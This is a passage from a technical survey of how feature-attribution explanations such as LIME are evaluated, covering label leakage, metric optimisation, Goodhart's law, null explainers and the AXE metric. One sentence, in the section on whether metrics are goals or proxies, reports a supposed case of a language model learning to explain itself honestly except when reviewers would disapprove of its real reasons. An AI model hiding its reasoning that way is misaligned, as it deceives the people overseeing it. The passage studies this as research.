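Leakage is most serious when researchers ask for an explanation of the true label. Suppose "good" and "bad" each appear independently in half of all reviews, and reviews are positive as often as the black box predicts. An EVAL-X model would give a positive label a 75% probability from "good" alone and a negative label a 70% probability from "bad" alone. When a review contains both words, an explainer that knows the true label can show "good" if the review is positive and "bad" if it is negative. For these reviews, the geometric mean of the probability given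 to the true label rises from 0.50 with the full review to 0.73 with one word. A single word can't contain more information than the whole review, so the improvement must come from the explainer's knowledge of the label.

Jethani and colleagues looked for this effect in heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They revealed the top-ranked features of each input in stages and recorded how well an EVAL-X-style model predicted the true label. On all three datasets, many class-dependent explainers scored higher with a subset of the features than with all of them. Errors in the trained model could also cause this. But two explainers that cannot leak the true label exceeded the full-input score by much less, which suggests leakage accounts for most of the excess.

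If the explainer explains the predicted class, the selected features can no longer predict the true label better on average than the full input does, because the prediction is itself computed from that input. An individual explanation can still make a class look more likely than the full input implies. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a class is certain when the first of two switches is on and the second is off, and has a probability of 50% otherwise. The first switch is on in 80% of inputs. When both are off, the explainer shows only that the second is off, and a reader who knows these rates would put the probability at $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$ instead of 0.5.

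The proposed alternative is a distribution-aware explainer, which considers all classes together and favours features that reproduce the full set of probabilities. It values a selection by

$$v_x(S)=-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)$$

The value reaches its maximum, zero, when the selected features give the same class probabilities as the full input. SHAP-KL divides this value among the features with the Shapley formula, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce the scores in one pass. REAL-X also counts as distribution-aware.

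For "good acting, bad plot", showing only "good" implies 75% positive and showing only "bad" implies 30%. Both are further from 55% than the 50% implied by showing neither word, so a distribution-aware method has a reason to show both. But the scores are harder to interpret, because SHAP-KL would give "good" about 0.02 and "bad" about −0.02 even though each word moves the black box's prediction by at least 40 points.

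The comparison gave mixed results when the class-dependent explainers used the predicted class. The scores below are areas under the curves from the staged test, and closer to zero is better.

| Data | LIME | Best distribution-aware explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.095 | −0.068 (REAL-X) |
| Retinal photographs | −1.594 | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) |
| Discharge notes | −0.614 | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) |

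LIME tied for the best score on the discharge notes, though its lead over SHAP-KL was well within the margin of error. The best possible explainer on this metric is distribution-aware, so the test was not biased towards LIME. Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware explainers over ones that use the true label, but leave the choice open when the alternative uses the predicted label. They also defend class-dependent explanations when a researcher explains the same class for every input, for example to find which parts of a molecule raise its predicted chance of stopping bacterial growth.

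### Choosing features without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis and colleagues derived a condition that rules out leakage altogether. The probability of choosing a set of features may depend on the values of those features, but not on the label or the values of the features left out. Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets this condition by hiding the whole input from the selector at the start. The selector picks the first feature without access to any values. Once that feature's value is revealed, the selector either stops or picks another feature based on the values revealed so far, and it cannot undo a choice.

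On the film reviews, such a selector might always check for "good" first. If it found "good", it could then check for "bad", because that word would change the prediction considerably. It couldn't show "good" and leave out a "bad" it had already found.

The guarantee requires the first choice to follow the same probabilities for every input. If the explanation may contain only one feature and all combinations of feature values are possible, the choice can't adapt to the input at all. Each further step requires another run of the selector, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs unless the selector reveals several features at a time. SUWR trains its own selector and predictor, so its guarantee covers the predictions of that system, not those of an existing black box.

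Oosterhuis and colleagues first tested SUWR on a problem with ten on/off features, small enough to calculate approximately how accurate predictions can be without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit, so all four must leak. SUWR stayed close to the limit without crossing it. On six larger synthetic problems, SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features and had the highest predictive performance of the five methods, though on one problem a fifth of the features it selected were irrelevant. The experiments did not include LIME.

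### How far the problem extends to LIME

LIME breaks the no-leakage condition because it queries the black box about every word before choosing which to keep. Suppose it keeps one word per review. "Good" has the larger effect, so LIME keeps "bad" only when "good" is absent. A reader who knows this can infer from an explanation containing just "bad" that the probability of a positive review is 5%, although it would be 30% if the reader knew only that the review contains "bad".

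This is much milder than L2X's code, because LIME fits a new surrogate for each input and no predictor learns to decode its choices. LIME selects a feature only if it is associated with changes in the black box's output on the perturbations, so an irrelevant background pixel would be selected only through sampling noise.

With two classes, the selection step can't reveal which class the user asked about, because LIME keeps the same words for both. A one-word explanation of "good acting, bad plot" keeps "good" either way. But if LIME keeps both words and the evaluator then takes the one with the highest signed score, the result is "good" for the positive class and "bad" for the negative, which reveals the class. *Don't be fooled* ranks features by signed score, and two of its three tasks have two classes. On those tasks, any leakage of the chosen class through LIME must have come from the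 ranking or the signs of the scores. With three or more classes, the selection step can itself reveal the class.

An evaluator can hide the same opposing words without LASSO by taking only the top few features of a dense explanation. Jethani and colleagues ran LIME from its public package and tuned only the number of perturbations, so their results don't show how much the selection step added. The choice of class is easier to control. By default, LIME explains the same class for every text or tabular input, so that choice reveals nothing about the label unless a benchmark requests an explanation of each input's true label.

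## What happens when explanations are optimised for the metric?

LIME chooses the features that help the surrogate imitate the black box, so any change in a contrast metric is a side effect. Other researchers have optimised these metrics directly by altering the black box, searching for high-scoring explanations, or training a network to produce them. None of them tested a LASSO step, but their experiments show how far a score can rise and whether the explanations also improve in other ways.

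### Changing the black box and keeping the explanation

Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the explanations. Their method works because a text with missing words looks different from an ordinary text. They placed a second classifier, a case detector, in front of the black box to identify whether an input is a complete text, only the words an explanation selected, or everything except those words. Complete texts go to the original black box. When the input is only the selected words, the combined model outputs 100% confidence in the label they were selected to explain, and when it is the leftover words, the confidence in that label is 0%.

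The worked example is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." The black box classifies it as positive with confidence 0.7, which falls to 0.4 when the selected words are removed, so comprehensiveness is $0.7-0.4=0.3$. The wrapper lowers the confidence after removal to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for a prediction with an original confidence of 0.7.

The experiments used five of the ERASER datasets, with the top 10% of each text's tokens as the explanation. The table shows the scores for LIME's explanations. The contrast is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which cannot exceed 1.

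| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, original → wrapped | Contrast, original → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.16 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.79 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.73 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.09 → 0.91 | −0.14 → 0.85 |

The wrapped model's F1 score on complete texts stayed the same on three datasets and fell by less than one point on the other two. The contrast reaches its maximum only if the detector is always right. For LIME's explanations, the detector's accuracy ranged from 88.9% on Evidence Inference to 99.8% on BoolQ.

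Random explanations of the wrapped model outscored every explainer applied to the original model, on all five datasets. On Evidence Inference, for example, random tokens scored 0.50 with the wrapper, while the best explainer without it scored 0.04. (The paper prints identical random scores for Movies and BoolQ, so one of those rows is probably a copying error, but the other three datasets show the same pattern.)

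A random explanation is easy to keep fixed because its tokens don't depend on the black box. Keeping a LIME explanation fixed is harder, since LIME queries the black box on texts with words missing. If LIME were run again on the wrapped model, it would return the old explanation only if the detector passed those queries to the original black box.

The scores are correct in the narrow sense that the wrapped model is a different function, and removing the selected words does cut its confidence to zero. But the new behaviour appears only on texts that nobody would submit except to test an explanation, so the increase in scores gives no information about how the classifier handles real reviews.

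Of the experiments on direct optimisation, this one least resembles a LASSO step. LASSO changes the explanation but not the black box's outputs, so it cannot inflate a score this way.

### Searching for the ranking with the highest contrast

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, a program could search for the explanation with the best score, and LIME would be unnecessary. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested this idea on a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They optimised the contrast, averaged over every possible number of top-ranked words.

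That target depends only on how the explanation ranks the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 120 quadrillion possible rankings, too many to check, so Zhou and Shah used beam search. It builds a ranking one word at a time, from first place down. At each step, it tries every remaining word in the next place and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings.

They then scored the result on four metrics that the search had not optimised. Two measure when the classifier changes its decision. The other two are rank correlations between a word's importance and the classifier's output, one for removing single words and one for adding words back.

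| Explainer | Contrast (the target) | Decision changes when the top word goes | Share of words removed before the decision changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation | Insertion rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
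| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search clearly beat LIME on the metric it optimised, with a comprehensiveness of 0.740 against 0.682 and a sufficiency of 0.020 against 0.033. With 100 partial rankings, it took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME, with a contrast of 0.697.

Results on the other metrics are more mixed. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change, is guaranteed to score best on two of them because they measure exactly what it computes. Beam search did better than LIME on the share of words removed, about the same on removing the top word, and worse on the deletion correlation. The share of words removed is also measured by removing words in ranked order, so it is closely related to comprehensiveness.

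Random explanations ranked first on the insertion correlation, and Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the metric. The metric adds words to an empty text from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in the prediction. A correct ranking puts words that oppose the prediction at the bottom, so the prediction falls before it rises, which lowers the score.

The flaw appears in the toy review, which starts at 0.30 and has effects of 0.40 for "superb", 0.20 for "moving", 0.04 for "film" and −0.12 for "slow". Adding the words in the correct order gives 0.30, 0.18, 0.22, 0.42 and 0.82, for a rank correlation of 0.7. Wrongly ranking "slow" as the strongest support for a positive verdict gives 0.30, 0.34, 0.54, 0.94 and 0.82, for a higher correlation of 0.9.

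Some evaluators avoid the dip by leaving out features with negative scores. Zhou and Shah point out that an explainer could then subtract a constant from all its scores until only the top feature is non-negative. The curve would have a single step, and the correlation would be perfect as long as removing that feature lowers the prediction. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to sparse selection. If an evaluator also left out features with a score of zero, LASSO with $K=1$ would get the same perfect correlation whenever it kept a word that supports the prediction.

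Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search was exploiting quirks of the classifier by favouring words that matter only in one odd fragment of a sentence. They added random noise to each explainer's ranking. Beam search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than the others' but stayed the highest, even when the noise had a standard deviation of four places.

In their most informative test, the researchers assigned labels at random, inserted words or sentences that revealed the label, and retrained the classifier so that it had to rely on these insertions. An explainer can't search for a high score on this test because it doesn't know what was inserted. The scores below are the share of inserted or replaced words that the explainer ranked at the top.

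| What revealed the label | Beam search | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted word | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An inserted sentence, for both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| An inserted sentence, for one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Replaced words, for both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Replaced words, for one class only | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Beam search beat LIME in only one row of the results, where removing the planted sentence turns the text into an example of the other class. Comprehensiveness rewards that kind of change. In the other rows, the two tied or LIME did slightly better, so beam search's higher contrast did not make it consistently better at finding what the classifier used.

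The search builds its ranking much as LIME's forward selection builds a set of features, but it scores each added word by the metric instead of the surrogate's fit. It also ranks every word, so the ranking has no ties.

If the black box adds up the effects of its features, ranking them by their true signed effects gives the highest possible contrast at every cut-off, so no search could beat an exact surrogate. The search's lead over LIME must therefore come from interactions between words, errors in LIME's ranking, or ties among words that LIME dropped.

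Beam search can also estimate the best and worst possible comprehensiveness for each input, as in *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). On one dataset, the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues use two additive models to show why equally correct explanations can receive different scores. The four features are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Exactly correct explanations score 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second model concentrates its reliance on fewer features. Edin and colleagues rescale each score so that 0 is the worst possible value for that model and 1 is the best, which gives both explanations a score of 1.

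### Inputs the model never saw in training

Hase and colleagues searched for sets of features instead of full rankings, using sets that contained 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a text's tokens. They limited each explainer to the same number of passes through the black box, typically 1,000 per explanation, so that no method could score better simply by using more computation.

The best method, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets of tokens. From each, it repeatedly tests an untried neighbouring set and keeps the change if the metric improves. Plain random search scores random sets and keeps the best. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points out of 100, but did better on comprehensiveness in seven of ten.

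LIME did poorly because random search directly optimised the metric used for the comparison, while LIME used its budget to estimate weights. The winning score is not a product of chance, unlike the R-squared of a surrogate fitted to a few noisy perturbations. The same masked text always gives the same output, so measuring the score again would give the same result. That leaves the question of whether the masked text is a sensible thing to measure.

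Hase and colleagues argue that when a model has not been trained on masked text, its outputs on such text are a poor basis for explaining its predictions. Suppose a classifier is trained on single words, and someone explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The explanation then depends on the classifier's output for a symbol that never appeared in training. That output comes from the model's starting weights and training settings, not from anything it learned about words. People expect an explanation to describe what a model has learned, so this one would mislead them even if the arithmetic were correct.

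To fix this, they also train the model on a copy of every training text with most of its tokens randomly masked and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much less erratic on masked texts. It also substantially lowered most of the comprehensiveness scores, as the table shows. Each cell gives the score for the standard model, then the score after training on masked texts. The SNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

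| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 → 75.3 | 87.4 → 84.6 | 88.0 → 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 → 36.3 | 55.8 → 31.6 | 72.8 → 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 → 34.0 | 42.8 → 26.5 | 56.3 → 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 → 22.1 | 32.5 → 18.8 | 37.7 → 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 → 28.6 | 35.3 → 22.2 | 40.0 → 27.0 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise when masked inputs are unfamiliar, because more sets of tokens can then push the model's confidence to an extreme. Consistent with this, the lead of parallel local search over LIME shrank on four of the five datasets when masked inputs were more familiar, falling from 20.8 points to 11.6 on BoolQ, for example. But the lead grew on SNLI, and the lead on sufficiency shrank on only three of the five datasets, so unfamiliar inputs explain at most part of the advantage.

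This experiment is closer to a selection step than beam search is because, like a selection step, it returns a set of a chosen size. It still provides little evidence about LASSO, because LIME didn't use it in this comparison and the winning method selected features using the metric itself.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the remedy to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned language models on 16 datasets, masking between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch, and used a statistical test to check that masked texts were no longer unusual inputs for the model. Explainers that work by masking then became consistently more faithful. Madsen and colleagues regard this fine-tuning as the step missing from Zhou and Shah's work, which had set the problem aside. They used beam search to optimise explanations of the fine-tuned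 models.

Neither remedy would stop the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built, because a text full of mask symbols is still easy to recognise even when the black box has learned to handle it.

### Training a network on insertion and deletion curves

Searching separately for every input is slow for images with tens of thousands of pixels. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel instead trained a neural network to produce high-scoring explanations. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the black box unchanged and learns from 10,000 images to rank the pixels of any new image in a single pass.

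The method depends on a link between insertion curves and feature selection. Let $T_k$ be the top $k$ of $d$ features. The area under the insertion curve is the average output over all values of $k$:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{T_k})=\mathbb{E}_{k}\bigl[f(x_{T_k})\bigr]$$

Training can therefore draw a random $k$ at each step instead of computing the whole curve. Each step keeps only the top $k$ pixels and adjusts the network so that the black box becomes more confident in its original prediction. Over many draws, this improves the area under the curve. If all the curves use the same removal operator, it also improves the deletion curve.

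A single ranking can be best at every $k$ only if the best set of $k$ features always contains the best set of $k-1$. Interactions between features can prevent this. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the output alone, and B and C add 3 but only when both are present. The best single feature is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both sizes. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but note that anyone who displays a single feature-importance map already assumes it.

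The scores below are the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, for 1,000 test images.

| Black box | Ra-NEM | Best other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three black boxes, although its lead over RISE on ResNet50 was not statistically significant. On VGG16 it came fifth, despite being the only method trained on the metric. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a good ranking from what it learned on past images, whereas most of the other methods, including RISE, examine the black box's response to each new image.

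The gains carried over to a related metric, the share of the image that must be blanked out before the black box's prediction changes. On ConvNeXt, this share was 21% for Ra-NEM and 44% for RISE. The rankings also depended on the black box, as they should. Randomising its weights produced rankings that had little correlation with the originals, between −0.10 and 0.18 depending on the model.

Ra-NEM also kept its lead when the evaluation replaced pixels with noise, zeros or a blur, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because training had used all three replacements. Versions trained with only one replacement provide a better test. On ConvNeXt, the version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on an evaluation that used zeros and blurring, almost the same as the version trained with all three (0.468). So the network had not merely learned to exploit one type of replacement.

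Ra-NEM has the most direct connection to feature selection, since its training objective is a top-$k$ selection step. But unlike K-LASSO, it chooses features for their effect on the metric and has to do well at every $k$ instead of one, which removes the loophole of choosing a favourable number of features.

### Is the metric the goal or a proxy for it?

Møller and colleagues argue that if insertion and deletion curves are what people mean by faithfulness, optimising them is a principled way to produce good explanations. Hase and colleagues are comfortable with optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency once the model has been trained on masked inputs. Zhou and Shah argue more generally that any metric defines an explainer (the one that maximises it) and any explainer defines a metric (closeness to its own output). They regard the usual division between methods and metrics as a convention.

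*DeepFaith* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that one way of scoring features is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. The proof assumes that a suitable explanation exists for a fixed way of measuring the effect of a perturbation. Different metrics can conflict, as they do in the four-feature model from Shanklin and colleagues, so the choice of which metric to optimise can still matter.

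On the opposing view, the metric is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly, so by Goodhart's law it becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives the example of a language model that explains its own answers. If trained on a faithfulness metric, the model could learn to give honest explanations except when human reviewers would disapprove of its real reasons.

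In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for Goodhart's law on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard ranked question-answering systems by how well their answers, and the sentences they selected to support them, matched human annotations. Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones. Among systems submitted in the same twelve-month period, the correlation between leaderboard score and human ratings fell over the years from moderately positive to weak or negative.

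That is what Goodhart's law predicts, but the evidence is limited. The ten real systems were spread over several years, so there are only a few in each period, and they may have changed in other ways. The leaderboard also measured agreement with human annotators rather than faithfulness to a model.

Hsia and colleagues take a position between the two camps, even though they named their paper after Goodhart's law. They don't regard optimising a metric within the rules as mere gaming, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. But they argue that a good benchmark should be hard to beat without real progress. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took genuine advances in computer vision, whereas their wrapper raised faithfulness scores without any comparable advance.

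The two views imply different results on metrics that nobody optimised. If the optimised metric captures faithfulness, an explanation that scores better on it should usually score better on other sound measures of faithfulness too, whereas gains on a weak proxy should be mostly limited to that proxy.

The results for feature attributions are mixed. Beam search and Ra-NEM both improved on measures closely related to their target metrics, which suggests they did more than exploit a formula. But beam search did no better than LIME overall at finding planted evidence, the test least related to its target metric.

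Experiments on chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, show weaker transfer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to score higher on one faithfulness metric at a time. Training on pairs of better and worse examples raised the target metric in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, model and metric, and training models to imitate only the high-scoring examples raised it in 26. The gains did not consistently carry over to other metrics.

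*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern. When models were optimised for a metric that inserts a mistake into the reasoning, their score changed by −0.002 on a metric that cuts the reasoning short and by 0.008 on one that replaces it with filler. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. These models learned to write different text, which gives them much more freedom than an explainer that can only rank or select features. The results are therefore a warning about optimisation, not an estimate of what LASSO would do.

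An improvement that transfers to a second metric can also mislead. The wrapper would raise the score on almost any metric that deletes the same words, including those that delete words until the decision changes, because they all query the black box on texts that the detector recognises. Agreement between two metrics is good evidence only if they don't share the weakness that the optimisation could have exploited.

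Optimisation is therefore easiest to justify when the explanation is used to support a narrow claim. If the claim is only that removing these five words lowers this model's confidence more than removing any other five, and the model has learned to handle missing words, then searching for the five words with the largest effect is the right method. The result doesn't support the broader claim that the model reached its decision because of those words. The metric is only a proxy for that claim, and the tests with planted evidence show that a better score may add little support.

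A LASSO step with fixed settings doesn't optimise the metric, because it doesn't use the score. Goodhart's law becomes relevant when someone tries several values of $K$ or several selection modes and keeps whichever scores best. Such tuning can raise a metric that uses only the ranking by a limited amount, but a ratio of score totals has no such ceiling. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, which used a ranking-only metric, LIME had an average contrast of 0.649 and the best rankings beam search found had 0.720. Unless the search missed much better rankings, no choice of selection step could have raised LIME's score on those sentences by much more than 0.07.

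## Which tests reveal an inflated score?

Feature selection is easy to switch off, so an evaluator can test its effect on a score by running the explainer twice on the same perturbations of one input, once with selection and once without. Everything else stays the same, including the class, the removal operator and the rule for ranking features. No published study appears to have done this for a contrast metric, so the procedure below is derived from how the explainers and metrics work.

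### Switching the selection step on and off

Turning on feature selection changes both how many features the explanation contains and which ones. To separate these effects, the evaluator can also score the dense explanation after cutting it to the same number of features and leaving the remaining weights unchanged. If it scores as well as the explanation produced with selection, the gain comes from the number of features, not from which ones were selected.

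The evaluator then rescores all three versions on fresh perturbations, with another removal operator, and on a black box whose true contributions are known. The film review with "superb" (0.40), "moving" (0.20), "crisp" (0.15) and "slow" (−0.22) shows why one extra check may not be enough. In the table, the contrast is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for the top two words by magnitude. The error is the sum of squared differences from the four true effects. The fit is the R-squared on a large fresh sample of equally weighted perturbations. LIME's word deletion gives each pair of columns a correlation of about one third, while independent deletion gives none.

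| Version | Contrast | Error | Fit, LIME's deletions | Fit, independent deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | −0.17 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dense, cut to two words | −0.17 | 0.063 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| LASSO, refitted | 0.67 | 0.072 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The two sparse versions have the same number of words, so the whole rise in the contrast comes from LASSO's choice of "moving" over "slow". The error shows that this choice did not make the explanation describe the four effects any better. But an evaluator who compared only the two sparse versions, on fresh perturbations drawn with LIME's sampling scheme, would conclude that LASSO had improved the explanation. Independent deletions reverse that result. Fresh draws from the same scheme can't reveal a choice that depends on the scheme itself, although they can reveal features that matched the output by chance.

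Different causes of a higher score should produce different patterns.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The surrogate's fit improves on the original perturbations but not on fresh ones | The selected features matched the output by chance |
| The contrast rises with one removal operator but not with another | The selected features matter mainly because of how the black box handles one kind of replacement |
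| The contrast rises, and so does the error against the true contributions | Selection removed or distorted real effects |
| The contrast rises and the error falls | Selection removed noise |
| The cut dense explanation gains as much as the selected one | The metric rewards a smaller number of features |

Fresh perturbations matter only for the surrogate's fit, because comprehensiveness and similar metrics never use the perturbations that produced the explanation. A gain that depends on the removal operator may still be genuine if the explanation is meant to describe only that kind of removal. Testing on a black box with known contributions can show that a combination of explainer and metric can produce an inflated score, but not that a particular score on the original model was inflated, because the two models are different.

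### Explanations that contain no information

Another way to test a metric is to use it to evaluate a null explainer, such as one that assigns random importance scores to features. If the null explainer does well, a high score on the metric is weak evidence of faithfulness. The null explainer should keep the same number of features as the explainer under test, because some metrics give sparser explanations higher scores even when the features are chosen at random.

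The six-feature model with effects of 0.5, 0.3 and four of 0.05 gives an extreme example. The metric divides the total score of the two relevant features by the total score of the other four. Suppose a null explainer keeps two features at random and gives them positive scores. In one draw out of 15, it keeps exactly the relevant pair, so the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The average ratio over many inputs is therefore also infinite, the same as for an explainer that finds the right pair every time.

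Random removal can also show how much of a gain comes from moving the cut-off. For the additive model with contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the signed contrast rises from 7 to 13 when the evaluator selects the best four features instead of the best two. The average contrast for randomly chosen features also rises, from about −2.3 to 2.3. About 4.7 of the 6 points therefore come from moving the cut-off, and the best features' lead over random ones grows only from 9.3 to 10.7.

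A suitable null for the surrogate's fit comes from shuffling the black box's outputs among the perturbations before running the explainer. Any fit that remains comes from the search for features. If the explainer selects five of 50 features using 100 perturbations, the shuffled runs would give an R-squared of about 0.2, so a real run with the same score would provide no evidence that its features matter.

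In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) included a random explainer when they compared metrics on four tabular datasets. They used the OpenXAI benchmark, two types of black box and seven explainers, among them LIME and SHAP. They report that the random explainer ranked "particularly well" on PGI and PGU, which add noise to the features ranked important and unimportant, respectively.

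This is hard to reconcile with the original OpenXAI results for logistic regression on Adult Income, where the PGI of random scores was only about a third of LIME's. Rawal and colleagues suggest that PGI depends heavily on the amount of noise, which could explain some of the difference. They also standardised the scores for each metric before plotting them, so the plots show the explainers' relative positions but not the original gaps between them. It is safest to run the null explainer with the same data, model and noise as the explainer under test, since a metric may score it poorly in one setting but not in another.

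Comparison with a null explainer doesn't reveal every inflated score. In the film review, "superb" and "moving" would usually score well above random words, even though LASSO's choice of those two leaves out the second-largest effect. Beating a random explanation shows only that the selected features carry some information about the model, not that they are the right ones.

### Predicting the output from similar real inputs

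Rawal and colleagues propose a metric called AXE (Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It tests whether the features ranked important are enough to predict the black box's output from other rows in the dataset, and it uses no altered inputs.

For each input, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest scores by magnitude. It finds the $k$ rows closest to the input on those features alone, ignoring all the others, and uses the black box's predictions for these neighbours to predict its output for the input. The final score is the share of inputs for which this works:

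$$\text{AXE}_n^k=\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y_i=f(x_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of inputs, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction from the neighbours, and $f(x_i)$ is the black box's decision, coded as 0 or 1. The search uses a different set of features for each input if the explanations differ.

Their illustration has two features and four clusters of points, centred at $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$. The black box outputs 1 whenever the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For a point at $(2,2)$, an explanation scores close to 1 if it ranks the first feature higher, because the point's neighbours on that feature almost all have the same output. It scores about 0.5 if it ranks the second feature higher, because the point's neighbours on that feature come equally from both sides of the boundary.

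Both explanations score zero on PGI when the noise is small, because a small change doesn't move the point across the boundary. Larger noise separates their scores, but it also creates points unlike any in the data.

The published algorithm searches for neighbours in the dataset that contains the input itself. With $k=1$, the input would usually be its own nearest neighbour, and every explanation would get a perfect score. An evaluator has to exclude the input or take the neighbours from separate data.

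The main test uses black boxes built to mislead explainers. On real data, each model's predictions depend only on a protected feature, such as race or gender. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, they depend on one or two decoy features instead, so the explainer ranks the decoys as most important. Hsia and colleagues similarly wrapped a text classifier so that it behaved differently on altered inputs.

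Rawal and colleagues constructed explanations that ranked the protected feature, a decoy or some other feature first. They scored these explanations on ten models trained on data about loans, reoffending and crime rates. A metric passed if it gave the correct explanations a higher average score than those that ranked a decoy first. PGI failed on three models, PGU failed on seven, and AXE passed on all ten. The table shows two of the models, each built to deceive LIME with one decoy.

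| Dataset | Metric | Protected feature first | Decoy first | Other feature first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | PGI | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| German Credit | AXE | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | PGI | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | AXE | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |

The pass rate makes PGI look more reliable than it is. PGI passed on the COMPAS model because it scored the correct explanations higher than the decoy, but it scored explanations that named some other feature about 11 times as high as the correct ones. The same thing happened on another COMPAS model that PGI passed. AXE gave the correct explanations the highest score on every model.

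PGI is calculated correctly in these cases. The models respond to different features once the inputs look artificial, so the test shows that PGI can measure behaviour that never occurs on real data. The test provides little evidence about LASSO, because Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, without a selection step.

Deleting small scores would not inflate a result on AXE, because the top $n$ features stay the same. AXE could also detect a selection step that replaced a predictive feature with an irrelevant one. But if an explanation keeps fewer than $n$ features, AXE has to choose the rest from features with tied scores. This matters when evaluators average over every value of $n$, as Rawal and colleagues do in their comparison of explainers.

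Correlated features are a more basic problem. If postcode predicts race perfectly in the data, AXE gives both features the same score for a model that uses only race, as long as rows with the same race are equally close on either feature. A selection step could then keep postcode instead of race without lowering the score.

An explainer could also game AXE by choosing a different feature for each input. Suppose the black box outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and an irrelevant feature's nearest neighbour has the right output half the time. With ten such features whose neighbours are independent, 99.9% of inputs would have at least one feature that gives the right answer. An explainer that searched for that feature each time would get an almost perfect score without naming any feature the model uses.

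The deception test also can't show whether a metric detects missing features, because each of its models relies on a single feature for real inputs. An explanation that keeps only that feature omits nothing the model uses on those inputs. A metric could therefore pass all ten comparisons and still fail to detect an explainer that keeps one feature when ten matter.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies AXE to choosing among models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways. The paper repeats the ten comparisons with the same scores, so it isn't an independent replication.

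The only information AXE uses about the black box is its predictions on the dataset. If two models make identical predictions for every row, an explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model uses race and the other uses postcode. AXE can therefore help to choose between models in a Rashomon set only where their predictions differ.

### Black boxes with known contributions

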